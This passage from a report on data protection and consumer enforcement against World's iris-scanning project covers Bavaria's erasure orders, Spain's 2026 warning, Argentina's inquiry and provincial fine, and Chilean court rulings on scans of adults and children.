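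The main dispute was about what happens to a code after its owner has registered. World relied on consent to compare a newcomer's code with the stored ones. It claimed a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, which doesn't require consent, as its ground for keeping that code and comparing later visitors' codes with it, which BayLDA called "passive comparison". World argued that requiring consent for this would defeat the purpose of World ID.

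BayLDA required explicit consent for passive comparison, whether World used whole codes or shares. It had found that anyone who merged the two holders' databases could reconstruct all the codes, so whether the shares were personal data depended partly on the safeguards against merging and on how the holders were related. This argument is narrower than the SIC's, and AMPC has changed some of the facts behind it.

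BayLDA ordered World Foundation to erase the codes and shares collected in its European operation between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024. The foundation also had to give users a way to have their data erased, and had to stop passive comparison until it complied. BayLDA reprimanded it for keeping codes in plain text until May 2024. The authority imposed no fine but reserved the right to impose one, and left the complaints about minors and a full technical review of SMPC for later.

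The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, and World appealed. It asked for "judicial clarity" on whether its technology meets the EU's legal definition of anonymisation, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*. No court appears to have ruled on the appeal by late 2026, so the deadlines have probably not started. In July 2026, Tools for Humanity was still telling users that nobody could link the shares to an individual.

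### The return to Barcelona

On 23 January 2026 Tools for Humanity told the AEPD that it would reopen in Spain the following month, with a new site in Barcelona. Users would get benefits linked to local or online services and digital subscriptions, instead of tokens.

The company could argue that its 2024 promise lapsed once BayLDA adopted its decision, even if the appeal kept the orders from taking effect. The orders may also fit the new arrangement badly, because BayLDA addressed them to World Foundation and wrote them for SMPC. Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary had since taken over responsibility for the Orb data in Spain, and World had moved to AMPC.

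The AEPD responded in February with a warning under article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR, which an authority can issue when planned processing *may* infringe the law. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) stresses that the agency was pointing to a possible infringement and had not established one. The agency can issue a warning even with incomplete information, so that the company can reconsider its plans. Unlike the 2024 order, the warning did not forbid anything, and Tools for Humanity could legally open the site without waiting for approval.

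The AEPD mainly doubted the company's claim that, because it did not aim to identify anyone, it was not processing the specially protected kind of biometric data. The GDPR's definition of biometric data covers personal data, derived by technical means from a physical characteristic, that "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. The AEPD thought an iris code used to check whether someone had registered before could meet this definition.

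The AEPD was also sceptical about "personal custody", World's name for storing the images and codes on the user's phone. World says this gives people direct control, but the AEPD pointed out that users can reach the data only through Tools for Humanity's app, so the company seems to keep some control. This is a fair objection to the claim of full control, though storage on a phone is still safer than a central database of images.

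The impact assessments also left questions open. The company had to show that the processing was necessary and proportionate, and to consider whether an alternative to biometrics would work equally well. The AEPD wanted it to assess each use of biometrics separately. Checking a face against a copy on one phone can be much less intrusive than searching for a match among everyone who has registered.

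The AEPD could not find the legal grounds for the biometric processing, or an explanation of how people could exercise their rights over these data, in the company's privacy documents. It added that consent and age checks would have to meet the GDPR's requirements. The published text does not discuss whether a free subscription could influence consent the way tokens did.

It is unclear whether the Barcelona site opened as planned. The AEPD does not appear to have followed the warning with an order.

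### What World would still have to show

The SIC addressed World's argument more directly than the AEPD did, by deciding that the fragments remain personal data. The AEPD focused on the code before the split and on the copy the user keeps. But the SIC, at least in its announced reasoning, treats SMPC and AMPC alike and says little about who can recombine the fragments.

In the three-party design that Bloemen and colleagues describe, any two holders can together reconstruct a code. Its security depends on the assumption that most holders are honest and that all of them follow the protocol. In a technical rebuttal, World would need to show that two holders are very unlikely to collude, be hacked together or receive the same court order. Using separate institutions helps, but separate hardware matters too, and Bloemen and colleagues expected the demand for speed to put the machines in the same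 data centre. An outside audit would be better evidence than a promise that universities can be trusted.

World would also have to show that nobody can misuse the matching process. Someone who could make the network check another person's iris would learn whether that person had registered, even without recombining the pieces of the iris code.

A September 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice gives World some legal support. It concerned pseudonymised data, meaning data whose direct identifiers have been replaced or removed. Bavaria's data protection commissioner for public bodies (BayLfD, 2025) notes that the court held such data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A university with one share could argue that it is such a recipient.

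But the court also held that the duty to inform people about recipients depends on the position of whoever *collects* the data. Tools for Humanity would therefore still have to tell people where the fragments go. The universities also take part in every search for a returning visitor, rather than only receiving data. World would have to persuade a court to judge each holder by what it can do alone, even though the system works only when the holders act together.

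## What have authorities in Argentina, Peru and Chile done?

In July 2024 the consumer authority of Buenos Aires province fined World Foundation over its treatment of consumers, and in January 2025 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the deletion of data collected from children. These are the firmest known measures against World in Argentina and Chile, and neither closed the operation. It is unclear whether any authority in Peru has acted.

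### Argentina's national inquiry

Argentina's data protection authority, the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública (AAIP), enforces the country's data protection law, Law 25.326. It announced an investigation into World on 8 August 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina*. IAPP's *Argentina's AAIP investigates Worldcoin* reported that the agency wanted to verify World's security measures and examine how it collected, stored and used personal data.

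The AAIP first asked World for information. Four members of the Chamber of Deputies then proposed that the chamber request copies of World's answers (De Loredo, Banfi and colleagues, 2023), which suggests that the answers were not public. On 11 January 2024 the AAIP reported on its progress. DataGuidance's *Argentina* describes the concern as possible violations of Decree 1558/2001, the regulation that implements Law 25.326.

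These steps were all part of an inquiry, which involved no charge or finding. It is unclear whether the AAIP has since closed the inquiry and, if so, with what result.

### The fine in Buenos Aires province

The province's production ministry, which handles consumer protection, ran a separate case. It began in early 2024, when the ministry and the provincial tax agency demanded to know what a person had to do before a scan, what data the Orb collected, and how World and Tools for Humanity were related. The consumer office said it was acting on its own initiative because the practices might violate data protection rights, according to El Marplatense's *La Provincia “puso el ojo” sobre la compañía que escanea el iris*.

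The charge that followed mostly concerned the contract. CryptoSlate's *Buenos Aires charges Worldcoin with consumer law violations* lists the terms that the province considered abusive:

- World could interrupt the service without repairing the fault or reimbursing the user;
- users gave up the right to make collective claims;
- the law of the Cayman Islands applied to residents of Argentina;
- disputes went to arbitration in California.

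The last three matter for data protection even though they don't mention data. If World refused to erase someone's iris code, that person could still complain to the AAIP, but they would have to bring any contract claim against the company alone, through arbitration in California and under foreign law. Few people would do that over a scan that earned them a modest sum in tokens.

The ministry also said that World's answers contradicted what inspectors had found. One contradiction concerned the scanning of minors, according to the news site CriptoNoticias. World denied breaking Argentine law and replied that the accusations were only "presumed infringements" that nobody had confirmed. They did remain unconfirmed until July.

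The ministry then fined World Foundation 194 million pesos and ordered it to remove the abusive terms, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Buenos Aires Province imposes sanction on Worldcoin* (2024). The fine, about 210,000 US dollars by CriptoNoticias' conversion, was roughly a fifth of the 1,000 million pesos the company had risked under the national consumer protection law. It is unclear whether the foundation appealed or paid.

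The ministry found that World had asked for iris and face scans in exchange for installing its app and receiving tokens, CriptoFácil reported. On that description, people gave something of value for a service, so they could count as consumers even though they paid no money for a World ID. The exchange therefore helps to explain why consumer law applies here, although in Brazil and Colombia it counted against the validity of consent.

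The reported measures did not stop the scans or require World to delete anything. World evidently still saw Argentina as a place to expand. ChainCatcher's *Chilean regulators require World and Rappi to stop conducting iris scanning activities* (2024) reports that the delivery company Rappi said in November 2024 that it had agreed with World to test a service for verifying humans there.

### Peru

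Peru has a law and an authority that could support a case like Colombia's. Law 29733 protects personal data as a fundamental right and makes the justice ministry the national data protection authority, according to a regulation by the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos (2024). A directorate within the ministry performs this role as the Autoridad Nacional de Protección de Datos Personales, according to the authority's *Balance de Gestión 2018*. The consumer agency, Indecopi, could also take up such a case.

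No inquiry, charge or sanction by either body is widely known, though one may exist. Colombia's SIC noted that World wrote a privacy addendum for Peru. Chile lacked a data protection authority, but Peru has one, so that can't explain any inaction by the Peruvian authorities.

### Chile's consumer agency steps in

Chile's data protection law, Law 19.628 of 1999, created no supervisory authority and no administrative sanctions, as Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2026) explains. The Transparency Council's role in data protection covers only state bodies. That left the consumer agency, the Servicio Nacional del Consumidor (SERNAC), and the courts to deal with private companies.

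SERNAC sent World's local operator a list of questions on 25 March 2024 and inspected two scanning sites on 8 April. The Corte de Apelaciones de Valparaíso (2024), a regional appeals court, summarised the results in a ruling that July. The operator reported that 257,656 people in Chile had accepted a scan since March 2021. (The ruling puts the end of the count at 4 April 2023, probably a slip for 2024.)

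Staff at both sites told the inspectors that they had been checking identity documents for only two weeks. Before that, they said, they had either not checked ages or sometimes asked for a year of birth. So the checks began at about the time SERNAC sent its questions. The inspectors also found no written material explaining the scan. A Tools for Humanity spokesperson later acknowledged that the company had made changes in response to criticism, CriptoNoticias reported.

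It was harder to establish who was responsible. A different contractor ran each site, and Grupo Optimistic SpA, a Chilean company that had earlier used the project's old name, oversaw them. It said it only gave potential users information and helped them with verification, and did not store or process their data. Tools for Humanity and World Foundation, which did store and process the data, were abroad.

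In August 2024 SERNAC filed a complaint seeking sanctions against Grupo Optimistic, alleging that World had not adequately explained what would happen to people's biometric data, according to CriptoNoticias. A Chilean court could reach Optimistic, but the drawback of choosing it as the defendant was that, by its own account, it had no access to the databases.

The complaint relied on both consumer law and the 1999 data law. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes how SERNAC treats protecting customers' data as part of a supplier's duty to act professionally. A company that handles an iris scan carelessly can therefore violate consumer law as well as data law.

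In November 2024, after more complaints, some about minors, SERNAC went further and told World and Rappi to stop scanning irises in Chile. It argued that a customer's agreement was not a "blank cheque" for using the data elsewhere, CriptoNoticias reported. Rappi replied that its pilot with World was meant for Argentina. SERNAC's notice seems to have been a demand rather than an enforceable order, since the reports mention no penalty for ignoring it. Brazil's ANPD later attached a daily fine to its own order.

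*Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, lists SERNAC's case as ongoing (Magliona, Reyes and Lisoni, 2025). It is unclear whether a court has decided the case since then.

### An adult who consented

Anyone in Chile can also file a *recurso de protección*, an urgent court action to protect a constitutional right. Moisés Sánchez, director of the digital rights foundation Kamanau, filed one after a scan in Viña del Mar in March 2024.

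Sánchez had booked the appointment to learn more about the system. A promoter explained the procedure, Sánchez accepted the terms by ticking a checklist in the app, and World gave him 10 WLD, worth 89,999 pesos. He complained that the app had treated him by default as agreeing to transfers of his data to Europe and the United States. He also said it had not told him that his iris code would be recorded permanently on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter. He asked the court to have his data deleted and to stop World from scanning anyone until it changed its privacy policies.

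The Valparaíso court found that Sánchez had gone voluntarily, received an explanation, agreed to the scan, and gained an economic benefit. It saw no clear right in need of urgent protection. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in December 2024, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), and left the blockchain concerns to the procedures in Law 19.628.

This is almost the opposite of how Brazil's ANPD treated payment. But the case was a poor test of the ANPD's argument, because 90,000 pesos was unlikely to pressure the head of a digital rights group who wanted to investigate World. The court also ruled in an urgent procedure, so its finding of no clear violation does not amount to general approval of World's practices.

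Tools for Humanity's defence deserves some scepticism. The company told the court that it followed the GDPR, which it called much stricter than Chilean law, but Spain's AEPD had halted its scans under the GDPR that March. The company also denied that iris data ever entered a blockchain and said users could ask for their iris codes to be erased. However, the erasure option that World described to the Bavarian authority had ended in early May. If it also ended then in Chile, it was unavailable for more than two months before the court ruled.

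### Children who could not

The Supreme Court decided differently when the person scanned was a child. In January 2025 it ruled for Rodrigo Lagos, a lawyer whose daughter had received WLD for a scan he had not authorised. It gave World 30 days to delete her World ID and all her biometric data from its databases, CriptoNoticias reported.

The same month, the Supreme Court ruled for a mother whose teenage son had been scanned. The lower court had rejected her claim because she had not given the date of the scan or proved that it took place. The Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing had not passed because his data was still being stored. It inferred the scan from a screenshot in which the app offered to restore a backup of his account.

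Only the boy's parents or guardian could give valid consent, and they had not, so World had no legal basis for the scan, whether or not the tokens influenced him. Grupo Optimistic again argued that it was only a service provider, but the court held that whoever collects the data must check the person's age and obtain valid consent.

The company also said that it erased minors' data. The judges wanted proof and suggested certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. This is a rather odd test, because certification can show that a company has sound procedures, but not that it has erased one boy's iris code. The order itself was more useful because it required reliable documents showing the deletion, but it did not define what would count as deletion if World had already split the code among several holders.

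### The new Chilean law is late

Law 21.719, published in the Diario Oficial on 13 December 2024 (*Ley núm. 21.719*, 2024), is meant to fill the gap in Chile's system. It largely rewrites the 1999 law along the lines of the GDPR and creates a data protection agency. The agency will supervise compliance and impose sanctions of up to 20,000 UTM, according to ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025). The UTM is an inflation-linked unit worth about 70,000 pesos, so the maximum is roughly 1,400 million pesos, well over a million US dollars.

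The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the agency should have been operating by 1 June. But in May the Senate rejected the nominees for its governing council, and in August the agency still did not exist, Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*. Business associations asked for a delay because companies did not know how the agency would apply the rules.

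The government's bill first proposed postponing Law 21.719 to 1 December 2027. The version that Congress passed in November 2026 sets the date at 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). It also allows the council to be appointed early so that the agency can issue its criteria before the law takes effect, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). If the government published the bill before 1 December, as it presumably intended, the law is not yet in force.

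As introduced, the bill would have allowed the agency to give companies of any size a written warning instead of a fine during the law's first twelve months, according to Cariola (2026). The existing text allows this only for smaller companies.

When the law takes effect, SERNAC will give up its role in data protection. If the new agency follows the Supreme Court's view that storage is a continuing act, it could then examine iris codes that World still holds from earlier scans. World would no doubt reply that the split codes are not personal data.

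### What consumer law can reach, and what it cannot

Consumer law lets an authority challenge contract terms that a data protection order might not address. Colombia's closure stopped the scans, but neither the closure nor the other sanctions in Law 1581 would compensate the people already scanned. SERNAC's director said during the 2024 inspections that the agency could bring collective actions for refunds or compensation if it found violations and harm, CriptoNoticias reported. But someone whom World paid and whose data never leaked could find it difficult to prove harm.

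The *recurso de protección* lets a person seek deletion of their data without waiting for an authority to investigate the whole system. It worked for two families in Chile. But more than 250,000 people there accepted a scan, and a court that hears one case at a time cannot realistically examine how World handles all their data. An adult who wants to sue also has to overcome the ruling against Sánchez.

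A data protection authority with powers like the SIC's can order a company to delete everyone's data and have an outside expert verify the deletion. It can also stop a practice that is still unlawful after the company rewrites its contract. In Buenos Aires province, World could apparently have complied by paying the fine and removing the terms, then kept scanning with the same Orbs.
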